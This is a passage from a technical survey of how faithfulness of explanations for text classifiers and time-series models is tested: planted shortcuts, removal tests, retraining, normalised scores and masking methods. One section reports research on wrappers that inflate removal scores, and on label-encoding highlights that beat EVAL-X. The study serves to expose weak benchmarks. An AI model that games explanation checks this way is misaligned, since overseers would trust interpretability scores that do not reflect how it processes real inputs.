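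They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On new texts with planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so no other words in those texts could have given away the label. On ordinary texts, the models trained on the mixed data remained almost as accurate as before.

The test counts how many of the one or two highest-scoring tokens belong to the shortcut. These are the results for short film-review sentences:

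| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
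| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

One of the simplest methods worked best for BERT. It scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, which lists the slopes for all the numbers in the token's embedding, and so ignores their signs. On the LSTM, the same method typically found one of the two tokens and missed the other. In the toxicity data with ordered pairs, a user would have to read about 13 tokens down the ranking to find both, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information directly past each layer. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

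Details of a method mattered as much as the choice between methods. Averaging BERT's slopes instead of taking their length cut precision from about 0.99 to 0.41–0.44. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, did no better on BERT than gradient × input. This is probably because BERT rescales the embeddings to a standard size before its first attention layer. Shrinking them all towards zero then barely changes what the later layers receive, so the extra steps along the line add no information.

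LIME worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it used the mask token. BERT's training data for the classification task contained unknown words but no masks. Masked fine-tuning is meant to remove this mismatch.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Planted changes can also test explanations that score features inside a language model rather than words in its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the numbers in one of the model's layers as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token. SHAP then scored how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.

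One test added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence, and another deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. The correct answers were the features whose activity changed. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

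The deletions did affect the language model. In 77% of cases, its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

Another reason may be that, for a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its current and average activity. Most features are inactive most of the time, so their averages are close to zero. If a deletion switches a feature off, its score will therefore be close to zero, even if the feature was important before. To find it, one would have to compare the scores before and after the deletion.

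The two edits also differ in size and position. An insertion adds a whole clause right next to the last token, where the researchers read the features, while a deletion removes a single word that may be much earlier. A fairer comparison would add and remove the same clause in the same place.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a small neural network as a probe and found that different methods can give similar explanations without being right about the language model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients ranked features similarly, with a correlation of 0.62, but each had a correlation of only 0.28 with the effects of changing the features inside GPT-2. The explanations may still have been true of the probe, a separate model that may not use the features the way GPT-2 does.

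### From planted inputs to deployed models

A method that works on planted data may not work on a deployed model. Gradient × input always found the single planted token in an LSTM on all three datasets. When the shortcut needed a second token, the method's precision fell to 0.76 on short film-review sentences and 0.35 on full-length reviews. A developer who had tested only the single token would have chosen a method that misses most of the evidence in a slightly harder case. Real signals may be even harder to find, because they can be weak, repeated in many places or mixed with other evidence, whereas a planted token settles the label by itself.

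Failure is more informative, at least for similar models. Arras and colleagues treat their arithmetic task as a minimum requirement. They argue that if a method can't explain a subtraction, there is little reason to trust it on harder tasks. But the results for BERT show that a method can fail on one type of network and work almost perfectly on another, so a failure on an LSTM is weak evidence about a transformer.

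Bastings and colleagues propose making the test resemble the intended use. A developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut can plant one in the real training data, train another model of the same type, and see which explanation method finds it. This is practical for a small classifier but much less so for a large language model that the user can't retrain. In either case, the test model is different from the one in use.

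The researchers also chose shortcuts made of words because a highlight can display them. If a model relies on a grammatical pattern or on the overlap between two sentences, a reader may be unable to work out the rule even from correct word scores.

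## Removal tests on text classifiers

Removal tests delete an explanation's top-ranked words or keep only those words. They can be run on the model in use because they don't require knowing the right explanation in advance. They have become the standard way to compare explanations of text classifiers.

### Needed words and sufficient words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two usual measures for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x, and let R be the set of words that the explanation names. Then

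$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

where x without R is the text with the named words deleted, and x_R is the named words alone. High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the words. Low sufficiency means that they were enough. Both measures assume a single predicted class, so generated text needs other scores.

Most methods rank every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as named. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Such averages descend from the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used to compare heatmaps of images. They replaced small squares of the image with random pixels, one square after another, starting with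 the most relevant. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

A good ranking makes the score fall early, which gives a large area. The test also works in reverse. If the least relevant squares are removed first, the score should stay high for as long as possible.

An explanation can score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and the model's probability of "positive" is 0.9 if either word is present and 0.5 if neither is. An explanation consisting only of "great" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because "great" alone keeps the probability at 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst value possible here, because "superb" keeps the probability at 0.9 when "great" is removed.

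The results are reversed for a model that needs both words to reach 0.9. Deleting "great" lowers the probability to 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 0.4, the best possible. Keeping only "great" also gives 0.5, so sufficiency is 0.4, the worst possible. An explanation that names both words would score well on both measures for either model, but a long review may contain twenty compliments, too many for an explanation limited to a tenth of the words.

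DeYoung and colleagues described their measures as a starting point and wrote that they did not consider the question of the right measures settled.

### Sentences with holes

Deleting words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. A removal test would count the comma as evidence of a good review, but the probability more likely fell because the altered sentence is odd.

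Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the data don't determine how the model responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on. That response depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. They think this is a stronger objection than the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. For one fixed model, they point out, there aren't two causes to separate, because all that happened is that someone replaced the words and the output changed.

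The paper's example is a BERT model that learns to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its output for "superb", a user replaces the word with the mask token and subtracts the new output from the original. The mask token never appeared in the training data. If one trained model happens to give it a probability of 0.9 and a second gives it 0.2, a word that both models score at 0.95 has an importance of 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second.

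Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removing words affects accuracy. They removed random words from texts in five ways and recorded the accuracy of ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets. They removed the same words with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed words. On film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

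These differences almost disappeared in models that had also trained on texts with missing words, a form of masked fine-tuning. The best comprehensiveness score that a simple search could find also fell, from 56 points to 32 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. So a large part of an ordinary model's score can come from its reaction to incomplete text. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of random starting weights from other causes of that reaction.

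The crude search drew random sets of words, ran the model on each and kept the set with the best score. With the same number of runs as LIME, about 1,000, it did better on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This is partly because the search, unlike LIME, optimises sufficiency directly.

But some of the winning sets also seem to score well because of how the model behaves on fragments. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, random search reached a sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning that the model was slightly more confident when given a few scattered words than when given the whole text. LIME scored 20.0. For models trained on incomplete texts, the search's best score was 15.4. This training changed sufficiency much less on the other datasets.

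### Likely replacements and partial removal

Kim and colleagues fill the gap instead of leaving it open. They use BERT to estimate how likely each word w is in the position of word i, run the classifier with each likely word in place, and take the weighted average:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid w, x_{\setminus i})$$

Here c is the class. A word's score is the log odds of the class for the original text minus the log odds for this average. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability of the class to 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a very low probability there, so it barely affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so the method saves time by skipping words with a probability below 0.00001.

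On 700 film-review sentences, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words one by one and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. Their scores gave 0.497, against 0.528 for scores based on zeros and 0.517 for scores based on an unknown-word token. The difference is modest, and the test favours their method because both take replacement words from BERT.

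The average also measures something different from a deletion. In a sentence about a film that was "a bit disappointing", the method scores "bit" as evidence against a negative label, because other likely words, such as "very", would have been harsher. A word that is predictable from its context gets a score near zero. If "superb" stays in the review, BERT will probably replace "great" with another compliment, and "great" will seem unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. Conditional Shapley values behave similarly, since they also fill gaps only with values that fit the rest of the input.

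Hase and colleagues included this kind of averaging among their five ways of removing words, and accuracy was often more than 10 points lower with it than with the best of the five. They removed 20% to 80% of the words, while Kim and colleagues stop at 20% because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the sentence disappears. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from replacements that are fluent but have the wrong meaning.

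Zhao and Aletras (2023) remove words only partly in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. If a word has an importance of 0.7, their version of comprehensiveness sets each number in its embedding to zero with probability 0.7, and their version of sufficiency keeps each number with that probability. This uses the whole explanation, whereas ordinary removal gives the same result for two explanations that name the same two words, even if one puts nearly all the weight on a single word.

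To compare the measures, Zhao and Aletras paired each real explanation with random scores and counted how often each measure gave the real one the better result:

| Measure | Ordinary removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft removal did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the numbers are low for a test against random scores, where a coin toss would get 0.5. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, because the measures set negative changes to zero and a tie doesn't count as a success. The test also assumes that the real explanation is more faithful than the random scores, which is what the measures are supposed to determine. An embedding with half its numbers set to zero is unusual input, although many networks are trained on something similar, using a technique called dropout that sets randomly chosen numbers to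 zero.

### Retraining after removal

Training a new model on incomplete text is a more thorough way to make such text normal input. Hooker and colleagues introduced this idea for image classifiers in 2019 and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For text, the tester explains every example in the dataset, masks the 10% of tokens ranked most important in each, trains a new model on the masked data and records its accuracy. The tester repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on, and then does the same with randomly chosen tokens. If the explanations found important words, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random masking.

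A slow fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies on "great" and ignores "liked", and the explanation correctly shows this. Once "great" is removed, the retrained model learns to use "liked" instead and stays accurate, so ROAR rates the explanation no better than chance even though it is correct.

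Their correction, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanations after each round of masking. The retrained model relies on "liked", so a faithful method ranks that word highest and the next round removes it. Madsen and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as removing the four informative inputs first, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On hospital records of patients with diabetes, which contain many repetitions, gradients passed the recursive test but not the ordinary one.

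To summarise a curve in one number, they divide the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. A score of 100% would mean that accuracy fell to its floor at once, and a score of zero or less that the explanation did no better than random masking. The table gives some of the results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa, a transformer:

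| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30% | 3% | 33% | 25% | 35% |
| Sentence pairs | 37% | 19% | −14% | 51% | 57% |
| Diabetes records | 67% | 57% | 11% | 58% | 26% |
| Questions about short stories | 78% | 73% | 26% | 34% | −28% |

No method was best in every case. Integrated Gradients did best on film reviews but worse than random masking for the LSTM on sentence pairs and for RoBERTa on the stories. The RoBERTa result is very uncertain. Integrated Gradients also took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient. Attention did better than the earlier dispute about it might suggest. Most of the fall in accuracy came from masking the first 10% to 20% of tokens, so the methods seem to rank the top few words much better than the rest.

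One drawback of retraining is the computation it requires. With steps of 10% and five random seeds, each method needs around 45 retrained models per dataset and an explanation of every example in every round. Madsen and colleagues consider this impractical for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

Masking can also leak the label. The explanations mark the words that support each example's correct label, so masking those words removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones such as "not a bad film". The retrained model can then stay accurate by treating "bad" as a sign of a positive review. On the story questions, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly after 60% of the tokens had been masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leaks can only make a method look less faithful than it is, but a comparison between two methods could still be wrong if one leaks more than the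 other.

The most serious drawback of retraining is that the test no longer concerns the original model. A retrained model can learn to use words that the original ignored, so its accuracy shows how much information about the label remains in the text. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe a type of model on a type of task. A developer can use these results to choose an explanation method, but not to check whether an explanation of one decision by a deployed classifier is right.

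### Scores from different models

Developers often want to know whether a new way of training makes a model easier to explain, and they compare removal scores before and after. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this comparison can fail even if every explanation is perfect. Take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

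Both f₁ and f₂ output 1, and the correct attributions are their coefficients. Removing the inputs of f₁ from largest to smallest coefficient produces cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The explanation of f₂ scores higher only because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

The best possible score on a removal test also depends on how the model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues tried every removal order for a model that needs only one input from each of two pairs, like the model that needed only "great" or "superb". The best average fall was 0.60, compared with 0.925 for a model that needs both inputs from each pair.

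The highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve differs just as much between trained networks. On very short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare such scores across models. One, by Hase and colleagues, compared ordinary models with models trained on incomplete texts. The study's conclusion that the scores depend on the training still stands, but the lower scores do not mean that the explanations got worse.

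The proposed remedy rescales each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ now both score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every removal order, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. The search took about a minute for a text of 100 words and ten minutes for one of 512 tokens.

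Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. On news articles, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. A developer choosing between methods for a single classifier can therefore usually skip the rescaling.

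A normalised score of 1 means only that the ranking matches the best order in which to delete words. A program that found that order by searching for it would get a perfect score by definition, regardless of how the model processes complete texts.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Someone who wants a high score can exploit this gap between fragments and complete texts. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to recognise three kinds of input: complete texts, the named words alone, and texts with the named words missing. They wrapped it around an ordinary classifier, which still handles the complete texts. The wrapper returns full confidence in the original class for the named words alone, and zero confidence in that class for texts without them.

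Predictions and explanations for complete texts stay the same, but on film reviews the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score had a lot of room to rise because the original classifier was still 78% confident on average without the words the explanation named.

The wrapper also raised the scores of random highlights. Hsia and colleagues score a method by adding comprehensiveness to the gain in probability from keeping only the highlighted words, a sum that cannot exceed 1. On film reviews, random highlights scored 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best real method without it, scored 0.37.

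The wrapped scores are correct in a narrow sense, because the wrapped model does lose all confidence when the named words are removed, but they don't measure how it handles complete texts. Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are inflated. The experiment matters more when a company reports removal scores for its own model to a regulator, or when developers train models to score well on these measures.

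Systems can still trick a benchmark that uses a model trained on incomplete texts. EVAL-X, another benchmark, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked texts to predict the label from the highlighted words. It is meant to catch systems that hide the answer in which words they highlight, like the selectors that Jacovi and Goldberg described. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the label in that selection that achieve the best possible score on EVAL-X.

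### Different measures, different claims

Even with honest models and ordinary text, the measures can disagree about which explanation is better. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a model of four inputs, which could be four words. Its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one word at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each name their two highest-scoring words:

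| Attributions | Words named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change, here with one word removed at a time. Different attributions score best on each measure. Those in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing each word, yet they come last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This is possible because words 3 and 4 are largely redundant with each other. Removing either one lowers the model's output by at most 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19.

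Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims, and that a list of highlighted words doesn't specify which claim it makes. They sort eight common measures accordingly:

| Claim | Measures |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict how the output changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The output depends on the named inputs | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
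| The named inputs are enough, or the others don't matter | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of inputs and correlates the change in output with the sum of their attributions. The insertion curve restores the inputs one at a time, from most to least important. The prediction gaps measure the effect of random changes to the inputs ranked highest or lowest.

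On this view, a developer should first decide what the explanation is supposed to show, then choose a measure that tests whether it does, because no single measure is correct for every explanation.

Measures can disagree even when they test similar claims. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations of models for tabular data and checked how often each measure gave the intact explanation the better score. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Infidelity, which tests a similar claim, did so 74% of the time overall, but only 35% when the damage was shuffling an explanation's values among the wrong inputs.

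The settings may partly explain this result. Selbæk and Hammer measured infidelity with small random changes to the inputs, and the formula multiplies each change by the attribution, which suits slopes better than contributions such as Shapley values. Whatever the cause, a measure that gives shuffled explanations better scores than the originals is not a good test of faithfulness. Nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for text.

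### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues use credit decisions to show how a setting can narrow the choice. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. Official guidance requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the notice must be faithful to the model.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices. It compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference among factors such as credit history, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

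The reference serves as the baseline. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the reference should be someone who was approved. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to help applicants improve, which favours a reference close to the threshold too. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its researchers illustrated the procedure with a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

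Joint effects are harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

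Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank the pairs differently in this case. Late payments and recent applications account for 5.5 points by themselves, more than any other pair, so they score highest on sufficiency. Correcting credit history and late payments would remove 7 points, compared with 5.5 for the listed pair, so a notice that includes credit history scores higher on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

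Comprehensiveness, or the effect of correcting one factor at a time, still isn't the right rule for every notice. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so a test of single corrections would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason to question the Shapley ranking but doesn't supply a rule to replace it.

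## Removal tests on time-series models

A tester can delete a word from a text, but a time-series model must have a number in every cell of its input grid. To remove a reading, the tester therefore has to replace it with another number, and that replacement determines what the test measures.

Suppose a patient's last four hourly heart rates are 90, 100, 110 and 120, and a model sounds an alarm whenever the latest rate is above 100. There are at least five ways to "remove" the last reading:

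| Replacement | New value | What the model now receives | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No heartbeat | Off |
| Average across patients | 80 | A sudden return to normal | Off |
| Previous reading | 110 | A rise that has stopped | On |
| Blur, here the mean of the last two readings | 115 | A slower rise | On |
| Value from a generator | About 120 | A rise that continues as expected | On |

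A generator is a separate model trained to produce plausible readings from the rest of the series. The last reading determines the alarm in the top two rows and has no effect in the others. All five results are correct, but each measures the effect of a different replacement. If the data are standardised so that every variable averages zero, the top two replacements are the same.

The choice of replacement value can matter a great deal for trained models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, tested a classifier of brain-wave recordings by replacing the 10% of cells that an explanation method called Dynamask ranked highest. The classifier's score was 0.816 when they used averages and 0.361 when they used zeros. When they replaced random cells instead, the score was about 0.94 with either value. On recordings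 of physical activity, averages and zeros gave almost the same result.

A further problem is that neighbouring readings carry much of the same information, so replacing one high heart rate does little if the next hour's rate is just as high. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced the removed reading and all later ones with the measurement before it. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) point out that this favours explanations that name early readings. In a 48-hour record, naming hour 2 removes 47 readings of that variable, while naming hour 47 removes two.

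Leung and colleagues suggest stopping the replacement once the variable has moved a set number of standard deviations from the first removed value. Another version also fixes the total number of replaced cells, which makes the comparison more even but removes less of any signal spread over many hours. They found that these choices can lead to very different conclusions about which explanation method is best, and they recommend reporting results from several versions.

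### Generated replacements

Tonekaboni and colleagues' own explanation method, FIT, uses a generator. It scores the readings that arrive at time t by how much of the resulting change in the prediction they account for:

$$I(S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1,S}\big)$$

Here p_t is the prediction from all readings up to time t, and p_{t−1} is the prediction from those up to t − 1. The third prediction, p_{t−1,S}, uses the readings up to t − 1 and only those readings at time t that are in the group S. To compute it, FIT uses the generator to fill in the other readings at time t many times and averages the model's outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal.

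Suppose the probability of an alarm rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when new readings arrive. The first divergence is 0.75. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the probability to 0.5, the second divergence is 0.02 and heart rate scores 0.73. If the new temperature alone would have left the probability at 0.1, temperature scores zero.

FIT therefore explains why a prediction changed, not why it is high or low. If a patient's alarm probability has stayed at 0.9 all night, the first term is zero and no new reading can get a positive score, even though the readings are why the probability is high.

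FIT also compares predictions only at the moment a reading arrives, so it misses delayed effects. WinIT, the method of Leung and colleagues, looks at later predictions too. To score a reading at time a for a prediction at time b, it replaces that variable from a to b, then only from a + 1 to b, and subtracts the second effect from the first:

$$I(a,b)=i_{a\ldots b}-i_{a+1\ldots b}$$

Each i measures how much the predicted probabilities change. If replacing hours 3 to 6 changes the prediction by 0.5 and replacing hours 4 to 6 changes it by 0.1, hour 3 scores 0.4. WinIT then averages the scores over a window of later predictions.

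Leung and colleagues tested FIT and WinIT on artificial data in which a spike in one variable changes the label. When the label changed immediately, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.803 for FIT and 1.0 for WinIT. When the change was delayed, FIT scored 0.002 and WinIT scored 0.996. The researchers built the delayed data to expose this weakness in FIT, so the large gap is unsurprising. On a harder dataset with hidden states, WinIT scored only 0.26.

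Replacing removed values with generated ones keeps the series realistic, but it makes predictable inputs seem unimportant even if the model relies on them. Replacing words with likely alternatives has the same effect in text. The explanation also depends on the generator, so an error in the generator can look like a property of the model.

### Learned masks

Other methods search for a small set of cells that accounts for the prediction. Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, gives each cell a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the cell's reading, and lower values blend in a blurred version made from neighbouring times. An optimiser then adjusts the mask for each series to keep few cells while preserving the prediction. Blurring removes sudden changes but leaves steady levels unchanged. A heart rate that stays at 120 all night is still 120 after blurring,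 so Dynamask cannot detect that the level matters.

ContraLSP (2024) also learns the replacement values. It does this through contrastive learning, which trains on comparisons between similar and dissimilar examples. It uses gates to push most mask values to zero.

TimeX++ trains one network to produce masks for all series. In the 2026 version by Zheng and colleagues, the method fills unselected cells with values sampled from the dataset, and a second network smooths the result into a realistic series. Training rewards masks for which the classifier gives the smoothed series the original label. It penalises large or fragmented masks, and smoothed series that differ from the filled-in one. Without this last penalty, the smoothing network could restore the evidence that was removed, because it also receives the original series.

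On four artificial datasets with known answers, Zheng and colleagues report areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.759 to 0.947 for TimeX++, 0.330 to 0.869 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.139 to 0.442 for Dynamask. A 2025 study of real hospital data changed how the test adds up the effects of removal and found nearly the opposite ranking.

### Effects that cancel out

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that removal tests had underrated Integrated Gradients because they removed all the top-ranked points at once. Suppose removing one reading raises the predicted probability of death by 0.3 and removing another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both at once leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test scores the pair at 0, although both readings matter. Removing them one after the other and adding up the sizes of the changes gives 0.6.

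Their measure, Cumulative Prediction Difference, does this for the K points with the largest absolute attributions:

$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

F is the list of class probabilities, and x_k is the series after k removals. The bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. A companion measure removes the lowest-ranked points in the same way, and for that measure a small total is better.

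Jang and colleagues applied CPD to a recurrent network that predicts deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They replaced removed points with zeros. The table also gives two older measures, both based on removing 20% of the points at once:

| Method | CPD, 50 points (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
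|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.001 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 0.234 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% | 0.016 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% | −0.009 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 98.9% | 0.003 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 99.1% | 0.000 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 0.127 |

Extrmask is a successor to Dynamask that also learns its replacement values. ContraLSP has the best score in the second column and the worst in the first. Jang and colleagues tested the 2024 version of TimeX++, so the low score may not apply to the 2026 version.

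The order of removal accounts for part of this reversal. Jang and colleagues removed 10% of points at once, using Integrated Gradients to rank them. When they ranked points by absolute attribution, 97.4% of predictions stayed unchanged. Ranking the same attributions from most positive to most negative reduced this to 85.5%, a better result than any other method achieved in that comparison. But CPD worsened, falling from 0.342 to 0.248.

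This shows that the older tests reward explanations whose top points all push the prediction in one direction. They are still a reasonable check when a doctor asks which readings support a prediction of death, because they remove the readings that push towards it together. CPD is suited to finding all the readings that influence the prediction, in either direction.

### Does the measure favour its own method?

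Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method could inflate CPD by alternating positive and negative points. Suppose, for example, that ten readings each add 2 to the log odds of death and ten others each subtract 2, so the probability is 0.5. If we remove the ten positive readings and then the ten negative ones, the probability falls almost to 0 and returns to 0.5, a total movement of 1. If we alternate, each removal moves the probability between 0.5 and 0.12, and the total is 7.6. Both orders remove the same twenty readings, which are all equally important.

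They ask users not to manipulate the order in this way, and nothing suggests they did so themselves. But ranking by absolute attribution mixes the signs, whereas methods that look for points supporting the prediction tend to group them. CPD therefore gives Integrated Gradients and TIMING an advantage unrelated to finding the right points. The companion measure provides some evidence that this advantage doesn't fully explain the results, because removing points that Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked low still changed predictions noticeably.

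The main test also favours Integrated Gradients and TIMING because it replaces readings with zero, and both methods measure the effect of moving readings to zero. When Jang and colleagues replaced readings with averages, TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients on the hospital data shrank from 7% to 3%. On data from boilers, however, TIMING's score was 66% higher even with averages.

TIMING itself changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows. The ordinary version shrinks the whole series towards zero at once, so the shape of the series never changes and many of the intermediate series are unlike real data. TIMING shrinks only randomly chosen segments and leaves the other readings at their true values:

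$$a_{t,d}=x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]d\alpha$$

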